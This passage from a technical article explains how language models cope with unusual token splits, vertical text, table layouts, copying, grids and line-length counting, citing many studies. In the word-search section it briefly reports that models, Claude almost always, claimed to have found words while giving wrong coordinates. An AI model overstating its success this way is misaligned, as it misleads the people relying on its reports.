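Although their training included few such splits, the models did most of the tasks nearly as well as with normal tokens. However, OLMo's accuracy on one set of easy science questions fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text was split into single characters. The models that did best with normal tokens also kept the largest share of their performance, and finer splits generally reduced performance more than coarse ones.

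The models must have learned something about spelling during training. Zheng and colleagues cite a possible explanation from a 2022 study by Kaushal and Mahowald, which is that knowing how tokens are spelled helps a model connect related words that have no token in common. For example, GPT-2's tokeniser has one token for "dictionary" but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries".

### Words that look misspelled to the model

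Instruction tuning was important. When Zheng and colleagues gave character-level text to models that had only been pretrained, the answers were full of errors such as "Yoou" and "haviin", though some of the answers still fitted the question.

The team gave Llama 3.1 8B two simple tests to separate understanding from writing, both before and after instruction tuning. In the first, the model had to repeat a word that the team had split in an unusual way. It succeeded 90.8% of the time before tuning and 92.0% after. In the second, it had to say which of two words was misspelled, when one had a real misspelling and the other only had an unusual split. It scored 48.2% before tuning and 55.8% after, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

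The model could therefore identify the word from its pieces but could not tell an odd split from a spelling mistake. Zheng and colleagues think this explains the garbled answers. A model that has only been pretrained continues a text in the same style, so it adds more misspellings. After instruction tuning, it answers in normal English even when the question seems badly spelled.

An unusual split even helped with some tasks. Llama 3.1 8B counted letters correctly 73.5% of the time with one token per character, compared with 66.5% with the usual split. Grouping digits from the right raised its accuracy in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%. The usual tokeniser groups them from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Grouping from the right gives 1, 000 and 000, so every number is split at the thousands and millions.

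### Languages other than English

These models are trained on more English than any other language. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages with six sets of tasks. The table gives the average relative drop in performance.

| Model | Random split | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
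| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Zheng and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, and its average drops in English were about half as large, at 12.3% and 20.6%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks.

Unusual splits normally produce more tokens, and the extra length could itself lower accuracy. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi selected splits that were at most 5% longer than the usual ones. On a set of science questions, accuracy in English was 88.0% with the usual split and 87.9% with the unusual one. In Hungarian it fell from 78.9% to 71.1%, and in Basque from 45.6% to 41.1%. Moving the boundaries between tokens therefore lowered accuracy in Hungarian and Basque even when the number of tokens hardly changed.

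Ghosh and Jyothi found that unusual splits tended to hurt models more in languages whose words normally take more tokens. In English, the models were also more likely to fail on questions whose words are normally split into many tokens. The study did not isolate the cause, and languages with more tokens per word also tend to have less training text and fewer vocabulary entries of their own.

The Gujarati results suggest that the effect of a split depends on what the model is used to. Ghosh and Jyothi left Gujarati out of their main comparison because Qwen's tokeniser already splits it almost into single characters, so a typical sentence has only about 13 valid splits. Gemma's tokeniser uses longer pieces and allows around 10⁶⁰. With one token per character, Qwen's accuracy on the science questions fell only from 54.3% to 52.8%, while Gemma's fell from 60.8% to 50.3%.

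Larger models did somewhat better. On a question-answering task, a random split lowered Qwen 3's performance by a relative 14.6% at 4 billion parameters and 10.8% at 14 billion.

Unusual splits affected the models' vectors as well as their written answers. Ghosh and Jyothi took the final vector of a sentence's last token and searched for the sentence in another language with the closest vector. With unusual splits, this search found the correct translation less often. A decoder with an added classification layer usually computes its label from the last token's final vector, so unusual splits could also affect its labels.

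### Why some models cope and others don't

Zheng and colleagues' models kept most of their performance with one token per character, while letter-spacing ruined the results of Altıntaş and colleagues' models. Both experiments split words into single letters, but a character-level split of "doctor" has a space only before the "d", while the letter-spaced version has one before every letter. Llama's tokeniser has different tokens for "o" inside a word and "o" after a space, so it represents the letter-spaced version as six one-letter words.

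Differences between the models probably also matter. Zheng and colleagues used decoders with 7 or 8 billion parameters, long pretraining and instruction tuning. Most of Altıntaş and colleagues' models had about a billion parameters, much less training and no instruction tuning. Tao and colleagues tested even smaller embedding models, and their tests included wrong letters, which removed information that an unusual split preserves.

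None of these studies gave unusual splits of unchanged text to a fine-tuned encoder such as BERT, so it is unclear how well Zheng and colleagues' result applies to an ordinary classifier. The closest evidence is the comparison with CANINE, which suggests that small encoders with subword tokens have trouble reassembling damaged words.

Size and training can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B kept 79.4% of its performance in English with one token per character but was also one of the models that lost accuracy on Li and colleagues' vertical words. The tasks were different, but the results suggest that the model can often put a word together from its letters when they are next to each other in the token sequence. In a vertical word, line feeds separate the letters, and so do pieces of other words if there is other text on the same rows.

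## What happens to rows and columns in a one-dimensional sequence

On a page, a letter is about as close to the letter below it as to the letter on its right. In the list of characters that a tokeniser receives, the letter below can be dozens of places further away, depending on the length of the lines.

### Neighbours on the page and in the list

Suppose all the lines of a text are equally long, and let W be the number of characters in a line, counting the line break. If rows, columns and positions are all numbered from 0, the character in row r and column c stands at position

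rW + c.

The next character in the same row is at position rW + c + 1, one place later, and the character directly below is at position (r + 1)W + c, W places later.

| Neighbour on the page | Distance in the list | With 40 visible characters per line |
|---|---|---|
| To the right | 1 | 1 |
| Below | W | 41 |
| Below and to the right | W + 1 | 42 |
| Below and to the left | W − 1 | 40 |

If "sun" starts in row 2 and column 5 of such a text and runs across the page, its letters are at positions 87, 88 and 89. If it runs down the page, they are at 87, 128 and 169, with 40 other characters between each letter and the next.

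The list also puts characters close together that are far apart on the page. The last visible character of one line and the first of the next are at opposite edges of the page, but only the line break separates them in the list.

The sequence loses no information as long as the tokeniser keeps every character. Dividing a position by the row width W gives the row, and the remainder gives the column. For example, if W is 41, position 128 is in row 3, column 5, because 128 = 3 × 41 + 5. BERT's tokeniser drops line breaks and blank spaces, so the distance between two letters in its token list depends only on how much visible text lies between them.

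### Lines of unequal length

Most real text has lines of different lengths. If L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on are the lengths of the lines, each including its line break, the character in row r and column c stands at

L₀ + L₁ + … + Lᵣ₋₁ + c.

The distance from a character to the one below it is therefore Lᵣ, the length of the upper character's line, including the newline. Suppose the first three lines have 40, 23 and 31 visible characters. A four-letter word that runs down column 5 from the top line has its letters at positions 5, 46, 70 and 102, so the gaps between them are 41, 24 and 32.

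Tokens of several characters add more variation. This price list has its numbers in a straight column:

```
90 trumpet
85 flugelhorn
70 clarinet
```

In the OpenAI vocabulary described earlier, "trumpet" after a space is one token and "flugelhorn" is four. If each price and each line break is one token, the prices 90 and 85 are three tokens apart, and 85 and 70 are six apart.

### Why a varying distance is harder to learn

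With rotary encoding, a model can learn to rotate its queries by an extra amount that cancels the rotation between tokens 41 places apart. If the queries and keys are otherwise the same for every token, a pair of numbers with speed θ adds an amount proportional to cos((k − 41)θ) to the score at distance k. Every cosine is 1 at k = 41, and at least some are smaller at other distances, so the token 41 places back gets the highest score, whatever that token is.

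This extra turn is part of the learned weights and stays the same for every text. In a text with 60 visible characters per line, W is 61, and the token 41 places back is typically 20 columns to the right of the one directly above. To find the token directly above in any text, the model has to compute the line length and then use it in a later layer.

The distance to the source also varies in copying. Wen and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer whose position signal depends only on distance cannot correctly copy every string of up to five binary symbols. Two layers with rotary encoding can in principle copy even much longer strings, but training may not produce the weights to do so.

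Other encodings have different difficulties with vertical neighbours. ALiBi subtracts a penalty 41 times as large for the letter below as for the letter to the right. An encoding that treats all distances beyond, say, 32 as equal can't distinguish the letter below from anything further away. BERT has a separate vector for each position, so it has to learn from examples that positions 87 and 128 are related in the same way as 88 and 129.

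### The same table by rows and by columns

Before a model can process a table as text, someone has to choose an order for the cells. This is serialisation, and the two obvious choices look like this:

```
By rows                           By columns

Columns: Name Instrument Age      Name: Ana Ben Cleo
Ana trumpet 9                     Instrument: trumpet flute clarinet
Ben flute 11                      Age: 9 11 10
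Cleo clarinet 10
```

When the table is written row by row, Ben's age is on the same line as his name, but the model has to determine that "Age" is the third entry. When it is written column by column, the ages are next to their label, but the model has to determine that Ben is the second person.

Neither row-by-row nor column-by-column order keeps both row neighbours and column neighbours together. Suppose a table has R rows and C columns, with one token per cell and no labels or separators. In row-by-row order, neighbours in a row are 1 place apart and neighbours in a column are C places apart. In column-by-column order, neighbours in a column are 1 place apart and neighbours in a row are R places apart.

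In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with artificial tables of 256 cells. Each question gave a value from one column and asked for the value in another column of the same row. They used 300 tables in each of five shapes, from 64 rows and 4 columns to 4 rows and 64 columns, and wrote every table both row by row and column by column. The next table shows the accuracy for tables written by column minus the accuracy for tables written by row, in percentage points.

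| Model | 64 rows × 4 columns | 16 × 16 | 4 rows × 64 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Coder 3B | −42.3 | −1.3 | +39.3 |
| Qwen 3B | −51.7 | −6.0 | +35.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −54.0 | +17.7 | +59.0 |

Writing by rows worked far better for tall tables, and writing by columns for wide ones. The content and the question were the same each time, so the difficulty with wide tables comes from writing them by rows, which produces long runs of values far from their labels.

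Almost all the wrong answers were values from elsewhere in the table, so Ma and colleagues could trace each one to its source. When a table with 4 rows and 64 columns was written row by row, Qwen Coder chose a value from the correct row 69.0% of the time but from the correct column only 4.0% of the time. When a table with 64 rows and 4 columns was written column by column, it chose the correct column 77.0% of the time and the correct row 7.0%. Picking cells at random would give 25% for the shorter dimension and 1.6% for the longer one. The model mostly chose from the right group of neighbouring values but from the wrong position within it.

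In another test with new tables, the team wrote the columns one after another but put all the labels together at the top. Accuracy across 16 table shapes was 6.0%, compared with 36.4% when each label was beside its column and 34.0% when the tables were written by rows. Grouping the labels at the top forces the model to count in both directions.

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues gave Qwen Coder a list of labelled records instead of a table, such as "Red=apple" and "Blue=river", and asked which value two groups had in common. With 16 values per group, accuracy was 33% when each group's records were together and 11% when the groups alternated. The two lists contained the same tokens in a different order. When words are written vertically, side by side, their letters alternate in the same way in the sequence.

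All three models are small, with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, and they often failed even with the better format. Qwen Coder was 49% accurate on the tallest tables when they were written by rows. Ma and colleagues did not identify a mechanism inside the models that would explain the pattern, although *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports internal signals for row and column numbers in a language model that processes tables.

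### Copying as a table with two rows

A string with its copy on the next line is like a two-row table in which each symbol in the second row should match the one above it. The copying errors described earlier therefore show how well frontier models match symbols between rows when the distance between them in the sequence varies.

Wen and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.6 Plus as well as the three models named earlier. The test strings had between 128 and 4,095 symbols. Some consisted mostly of one letter, and others contained many near-repetitions. In a more practical task, the models had to rewrite 200 to 500 measurements as a Python list.

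The models seem to match similar stretches of text instead of counting positions. This works for ordinary prose, where a run of several words seldom occurs twice, but fails on a string such as "abababbabab", where the same short sequences of letters repeat.

In one test that supports this, the team repeated a block of 4 to 10 letters to make a 1,000-letter string, then changed letters at random. Strings with more changes were less repetitive and led to fewer errors, whereas a program that counted positions would do equally well on all the strings.

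Small transformers trained from scratch showed signs of both matching and counting. They attended partly to the markers at the start and end of the string, which could help a model count, and partly to positions with similar surroundings. In a failed copy, the last layer attended to the correct symbol but also to wrong ones nearby, at regular intervals.

The team switched off extended reasoning for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for Gemini, so these models might have done better with more time to count. The tests date from June 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

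### A row number and a column number for each token

Wen and colleagues propose a remedy, 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row number and a column number instead of a single position number. The first token is in row 0, column 0. The column number goes up by one with each token in a row. After a line break, the row number goes up by one and the column number returns to 0. 2D-RoPE then rotates half of each query and key according to the row number and the other half according to the column number.

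If each character is one token, the letters of the vertical "sun" in the text with 40-character lines now have the coordinates (2, 5), (3, 5) and (4, 5). Each letter is one row below the last and in the same column, whatever the line length, so a model can learn "one row up, same column" as a fixed rule.

Wen and colleagues pretrained language models of three sizes with ordinary rotary encoding, 2D-RoPE, and a mixture that alternated between the two across layers. They then fine-tuned the models to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The table shows the percentage of strings that the largest models (1.4 billion parameters) copied without error.

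| Type of string | Encoding | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven mix of two symbols | Ordinary | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Mixture | 100.0 | 73.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| | 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |
| Many near-repetitions | Ordinary | 21.6 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Mixture | 100.0 | 98.1 | 55.3 | 5.5 |
| | 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 87.3 |

The fine-tuning data contained only uneven mixes, so the results for near-repetitions also show that the skill carried over to a new kind of string. Smaller models gained less on the longest strings. A 350-million-parameter model with 2D-RoPE copied 33.4% of uneven mixes at 4K and 2.4% at 8K, while one with the ordinary encoding copied none.

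The change had little effect on other abilities. On a set of common-sense tests, the largest model scored 46.8 with 2D-RoPE and 45.9 with the ordinary encoding, while the smallest scored 40.4 with 2D-RoPE and 41.4 with the ordinary encoding.

2D-RoPE depends on line breaks. When the team replaced the line break between a string and its copy with an asterisk, 2D-RoPE lost most of its advantage. Auto-2D-RoPE, a variant that learns when to start a new row, still copied strings longer than those it was trained on. A tokeniser such as BERT's removes line breaks, so 2D-RoPE would put the whole text in row 0.

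Another limitation is that the column number counts tokens, not characters. If the price list had the names first and the prices aligned on the right, the price after "flugelhorn" would have a higher column number than the one after "trumpet". Wen and colleagues did not test vertical words or text classification, so we can only infer a benefit for either.

Models built for tables avoid this problem by numbering cells instead of tokens. *Structural Deep Encoding for Table Question Answering* (2025) gives the formula used in TAPAS, a table model from 2020:

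new vector = token vector + row vector + column vector.

All the tokens in a cell get the same row vector and the same column vector. *TableLoRA* (2025) adds similar row and column numbers to a large language model and gives any text outside the table 0 for both. These methods need the positions of the cells before the model runs. A spreadsheet provides them, but a comment in which someone has arranged letters with spaces does not.

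### Matrices and grids as text and as images

An image keeps neighbours above and below close together, so comparing images with text is one way to measure how much serialisation hurts performance. *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization* (Lo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-4-9B, fine-tuned on tasks written as text, with Glyph, a version of GLM with an image encoder, fine-tuned on pictures of the same tasks.

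In one task, the model had to transpose a square matrix, turning its rows into columns. For an N × N matrix with one token per number, and without separators, the entry in row i and column j of the answer comes from row j and column i of the input. If the answer starts S places after the input, the distance between the two is

S + (iN + j) − (jN + i) = S + (i − j)(N − 1).

This distance would always be S in plain copying, but transposing an N × N matrix produces 2N − 1 different distances, which is 23 for a 12 × 12 matrix and 39 for a 20 × 20 one.

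The second task was Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to its eight neighbours. The table shows how often the models got every cell right when trained and tested on grids of the same size.

| Task | Size | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transpose | 12 × 12 | 92.7% | over 90% |
| Transpose | 20 × 20 | 0.8% | 90.8% |
| Game of Life | 4 × 4 | 86.5% | over 99.7% |
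| Game of Life | 8 × 8 | 46.6% | over 99.7% |

These scores exaggerate how quickly the text versions deteriorate as the grid grows, because one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. If errors were independent, the Game of Life scores of 86.5% for 16 cells and 46.6% for 64 cells would mean nearly the same accuracy per cell, 99.1% and 98.8%. Transposing did get harder. By the same calculation, its error rate per cell rose from about 0.05% to 1.2%.

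Errors in transposing were concentrated in the lower right of the matrix, while errors in the Game of Life were spread over the grid. Lo and colleagues relate this difference to the tasks, since transposing depends on rows and columns across the whole matrix, while the Game of Life depends only on adjacent cells.

The third task, splitting a matrix into two triangular ones, gave less consistent results. Models trained on 3 × 3 matrices scored 99.8% with text and 98.3% with images at that size, but on 4 × 4 matrices the text model scored 15.3% and the image model 88.4%. A text model trained on three sizes together scored below 1% on all of them. Because text was enough to learn the smallest size when trained on it alone, the low scores may reflect a failure of that training run more than a limit of the text format.

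Images might help for reasons unrelated to layout, since the two models differ in more than their input. To check this, Lo and colleagues made images of the matrix written as a running string. Given these images, Glyph was worse at transposing the matrix than GLM was with text. The benefit of using images therefore depended on how the matrix was arranged in them.

### Word searches in a grid of letters

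A word search is closer to the vertical text that causes trouble for classifiers. Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Stuck in the Matrix*, hid one word in a square grid of letters and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the coordinates of the word's letters. The grids ranged from 5 × 5 to 100 × 100, and the words ran in all eight directions. Answers with only some of the right coordinates got partial credit.

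For three-letter words in the five smallest grids, GPT-4o scored 15%, GPT-4.1 72.5% and Claude 95%. In the five largest grids, none scored above 2%. Wrong coordinates often came with a claim that the word had been found, and in Claude's output they almost always did.

Accuracy was highest for words written left to right, lower for words written backwards, and lowest for words running up the page. If each letter in an N × N grid is one token, adjacent letters of a backwards word are still next to each other in the sequence, but adjacent letters of a vertical word are N + 1 tokens apart, counting the line break as one token.

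Bai and colleagues then removed the spaces between letters, which made accuracy fall faster as the grids grew. The tokeniser combined neighbouring letters into chunks that often didn't line up with the hidden word, even when it ran from left to right. Neither listing every letter with its row and column number nor asking for step-by-step reasoning helped significantly. Coordinates written in the text are evidently less useful than coordinates built into the attention scores.

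The team ran each setting only ten times, and some results are odd. For example, the models did better with nine-letter words than with six-letter ones. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

### Newer models on small grids

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, tested newer models on boards for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid. They showed the models each board both as an image and as text, with one line of characters per row. The first question asked for the row and column of a marked cell, on boards of up to 12 × 12 cells. The second asked what that cell contained. The mark was in a second text grid below the board, so the model had to find the same place in both grids. The third asked what would happen if the player moved one step in a given direction.

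| Model, with text input | Find the marked cell | Name its content | Predict one move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 83.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 81.2% | 27.5% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 24.2% | 22.0% |
| Random guess | under 3% | 20% | 20% |

The strongest models can therefore navigate a small text grid almost without error, but smaller ones often can't. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct usually gave the right coordinates for the mark but seldom named what was at those coordinates on the board. As in copying, the distance between the mark and the matching place on the board depends on the size of the grid.

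The models' errors in predicting moves also came mostly from failing to locate cells. When Zhang and colleagues left out the board and stated what the next two cells in the player's path contained, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct was right 98.3% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter Instruct model 96.3%, so both could apply the rules when given the cells' contents.

Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, predicted 85.7% of moves correctly with its reasoning mode on and 22.3% with it off. In reasoning mode, a model can write out intermediate steps, such as the player's row and column, before it answers.

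The study also limits what one can conclude from Lo and colleagues' results, because an image preserves the layout but a model still needs training to use it. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking found the marked cell in 83.3% of text grids but only 23.3% of images. Labelling the rows and columns raised the image score to 75.4%.

### From written answers to labels

The tests on tables, copying, matrices and grids all required a model to generate an answer. Positions are calculated the same way for a classifier, because its encoder receives the same kind of list, but the accuracy figures don't carry over directly. A classifier can often give the right label without recovering every cell. If "delicious" appears intact in one table cell, a sentiment classifier may not need to know which row it is in. Layout matters more when the label depends on how cells relate, or when the word that decides the label is written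 vertically.

An encoder also has less opportunity to work out a layout than a model that reasons in writing, because it computes its label in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. In this respect it resembles Qwen3-8B with reasoning off. Fine-tuning could still teach the encoder to read a particular layout.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) provide direct evidence on classification with *TabFact*, a collection of about 118,000 statements on 16,000 Wikipedia tables. They fine-tuned BERT to label each statement true or false according to its table. Simple statements concern a single row, and complex ones involve several rows, for example in counts or comparisons.

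| What BERT received with the statement | All statements | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| No table | 50.5% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| Cells joined by separators, row by row | 50.4% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Sentences, column by column | 57.0% | 60.6% | 54.3% |
| Sentences, row by row | 65.1% | 79.1% | 58.2% |

The sentences followed a template, such as "row one's game is 51; the date is February". Writing them by rows instead of columns raised accuracy by 18.5 points on simple statements but by only 3.9 on complex ones. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that a model does best when the order keeps the cells it needs together, since a simple statement needs the cells of one row. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that row order is closer to the text BERT learned from, because people usually describe a table row by row, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

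BERT did no better with bare cells than with no table, even though it received the column names as an extra signal and the position count restarted in each cell. BERT's pretraining had not included such signals, and it did not learn to use them during fine-tuning. *TabVer* (2024) reports that TAPAS, a BERT-type encoder with row and column vectors, reached about 82% on the same task. TAPAS also had extra pretraining on tables, so the vectors may not explain the whole difference.

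The order of a table's rows may affect its label, even when each row stays intact. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) tested embedding models, which, like a classifier, reduce a whole table to one vector. Rows close to the header influenced the vector more than rows further down, and moving a row from the top to the middle weakened its effect. A classifier with the same bias could label a table differently after someone re-sorted its rows, though the study measured search results, not labels.

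## How language models recover some layout from tokens

Many texts in language models' training data, such as emails, court rulings, program code and scanned articles, have a fixed maximum line width. When a model continues such a text, it often ends the lines in the right place, even though the tokens don't include a count of the characters in each line.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic published in October 2025, gives detailed evidence that a model can recover part of a text's layout from tokens alone. It traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

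### Where to end a line

The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose to maximum line widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5, without splitting any words. The model had to infer the width from the earlier lines. By the third line, it predicted the line breaks with high probability at every width.

In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which takes up ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight are left, so the right continuation is a line break. In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which fits.

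To get both cases right, the model has to compute the number of characters in the line so far, the maximum width and the length of the next word.

### Adding up token lengths

A token's embedding contains information about how long the token is, and attention can add these lengths up. The paper's appendix gives a simplified version with one attention head (one of the attention computations that run in parallel within a layer). The head gives every token since the last line break the same small weight α and puts the rest of its attention on the line break. If the line break contributes 0 and every other token contributes its length ℓ, the output is

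α × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓⱼ),

which is the character count multiplied by a constant. With α = 0.02, the tokens "element", " with" and " atomic" give 0.02 × (7 + 5 + 7) = 0.38. The method works for lines of up to 1/α tokens, here 50, because attention weights can't add up to more than 1.

The heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku work more roughly. One head attends to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line, and its output favours character counts between 5 and 20. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. Once it no longer attends to the line break, its output favours a count of about 40, because about eight tokens of five characters each have passed. It lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long.

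Other heads make similar estimates at other distances from the line break, and the model adds these estimates. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%.

### Why the count lies on a curve

To find out how the model stores the count, the researchers trained probes, small separate models that estimate a quantity from a token's vector. A linear probe on an early layer had an R² of 0.985, where 1 would mean perfect estimates. Another type of probe, which chose among the 150 possible counts, was typically off by about five characters.

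The model stores the count as a position on a twisting curve rather than as one number that grows along the line. The researchers found the curve by averaging the vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages.

A curve is useful because attention compares vectors by multiplying them, using the dot product. If the model stored the count and the width as plain numbers, the score would keep rising with the count instead of peaking when the line is full. With a width of 50, counts of 40, 50 and 60 would score 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000. If the model instead stores each number as an arrow that turns as the number grows, as in rotary encoding, the dot product is highest when the two arrows point the same way.

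The curve also keeps 150 counts far enough apart without the very long vectors a straight line would need or a separate dimension for each of them.

### Comparing the count with the width

The model stores the length of each finished line in the vector of the line break that ends it. Certain attention heads compare this length with the current line's character count. Their query and key matrices rotate the curve that represents counts relative to the curve that represents widths, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Because the width comes from the text, the same weights work for lines of any length, unlike a fixed offset between rows.

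A single head of this kind isn't enough. One produces similar output whether 5 or 17 characters remain, but others turn the curves by different amounts and can distinguish the two cases.

The model then computes whether the next word fits in the remaining space. It represents that space and the length of the predicted word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. The researchers placed such a boundary using average vectors and tested it on real text. Places followed by a line break scored higher than places that weren't in 91% of pairwise comparisons. Some errors arose because the model had predicted the wrong next word.

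### Changing the count inside the model

A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so the researchers also changed the vectors directly. When they erased the directions that hold the count, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, they erased the same number of random directions.

They also replaced the count of 42 in the aluminum example with other counts, without changing the text. Changing the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break, and so was altering the signal for the remaining space. These experiments are stronger evidence than the probes because they show that the model's output depends on the count.

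The researchers don't know how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width, and they did not examine documents whose width changes partway through.

### Visual illusions in text

People misjudge the length of a line when arrowheads at its ends point inwards or outwards. The researchers looked for a similar effect in text. They noticed that some attention heads that normally link one line break to the previous one also attend to a pair of symbols used in code diffs. In a diff, these symbols mark a place where it can make sense to restart the count.

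When the researchers put this pair into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, the heads divided their attention between the symbols and the line break. This disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 without the pair.

The team then tried 180 different two-character sequences. Most moderately lowered the probability of a line break, which usually remained the most likely next token. A few sequences, mostly ones common in program code or used as separators, had a much larger effect, and many of these also drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break. The same trick misled the model when it had to identify the shorter of two pieces of text. The model's count therefore depends on learned cues about where a line starts, and it can be wrong when such a cue appears in an unusual place.

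### The same count in other models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), T-Tech researchers repeated the line-breaking test on models that anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model's top prediction contained a line break where one was due.

| Model | Line breaks predicted |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest to largest | 12.3–19.7% |
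| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 36.1% |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 63.8% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 39.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters and up | 60.7–67.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 63.9–75.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 71.1–78.1% |

Model size affects scores within the Pythia and Qwen3 families but doesn't explain the differences between families. The largest GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters, scored 44 points lower than a Pythia model with 410 million. T-Tech attributes this mainly to the training data and how much formatted text it contained. GPT-2's tokeniser keeps every line break, so keeping them is evidently not enough for a model to learn to count.

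The models that did well at the task tended to have a clearer internal count. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.87 on Gemma 2 9B and 0.36 on GPT-2.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a related mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model for sentences with a given number of words and identified three attention heads whose combined output grows as the end of the sentence approaches. The same heads use lengths that the model has to infer. In one experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of equal length followed by a third. They replaced the vectors at the marks ending the first two strings with vectors from a prompt with shorter strings. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

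Dunefsky and colleagues next searched 10,000 passages for places where these heads were especially active. These included the ends of cells in text tables that use spaces to align their columns, where the row above determines a cell's width. The signal is therefore present in tables, but the team did not test whether the model needs it there. The researchers in the Anthropic study also did not test whether the model needs the row and column signals, because they changed only the line-breaking signals.

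### Training on the shape of the count

If a neat curve helps a model to count, making the curve neater should improve its line breaks. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. In this model, the averages for different counts lie close to a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. An ideal helix places the count v at

(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T), v/T),

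where T is the number of characters per turn. The first two numbers go round in a circle while the third rises steadily. When the team erased the three dimensions that contain the helix, the model's line breaks became much less accurate, while erasing three random dimensions had no effect.

The team then trained small additions to the model in two ways, using widths of up to 150 characters. One version learned from the correct line breaks. The other learned only to move its internal counts closer to an ideal helix, with no information about whether its output was right. The team tested widths of up to 300 characters. They measured error as the number of characters by which a model's first predicted line break missed the target width, allowing for the length of the next word.

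| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Average error, in characters | Fit to an ideal helix (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on correct line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained on the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |
| Original, with helix values copied from either trained version | 12.9 | – |

Training on the helix removed nearly half the error. When at least five earlier lines were available, this version was only about 0.4 characters worse than the one trained on correct line breaks. This supports the earlier account of what the curve is for.

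However, copying the improved helix into the original model barely helped (last row of the table), so training must also have changed something outside those three dimensions. The version with the neatest helix also did not make the fewest errors.

Todd and colleagues also found that the original model made larger errors on wide lines and on texts with few earlier lines. They suggest that a model's internal count is least accurate for values that are rare in its training data.

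The number of characters since the last line break serves as a column number, so a model could in principle find the letter above another by looking in the previous line for a token with the same count. None of these studies reports a model doing this. If the count is typically off by about five characters, as the early-layer probes in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest, it would be too imprecise to pick out one letter in a full row.

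### Pictures made of characters

To end a line, a model has to count along one row. Models are much worse at recognising pictures made of characters (ASCII art), which requires relating many rows to each other.

*ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,526 such pictures by human artists, showing 359 different things. The model chooses what a picture shows from four options, so guessing would give 25%. The wrong options come from the same group as the right one, and annotators removed any written words that gave away the answer. Three people who each tried 100 pictures averaged 98.3%. The team has since added newer models, up to GPT-5.

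In *ASCIIBench*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2025) set a similar four-option task with 5,135 pictures in 752 classes. Both teams gave models each picture as text and as an image of that text. The scores below weight every class equally.

| Test | Model | From text | From an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCIIEval | GPT-5 | 55.9% | 87.8% |
| ASCIIEval | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% | 83.1% |
| ASCIIEval | GPT-4o | 43.4% | 82.6% |
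| ASCIIEval | DeepSeek-V3 | 35.9% | – |
| ASCIIEval | Claude Opus 4 | 31.3% | 40.4% |
| ASCIIBench | GPT-4o | 80.3% | 82.2% |
| ASCIIBench | GPT-5-mini | 62.0% | 84.1% |
| ASCIIBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.2% | 76.9% |
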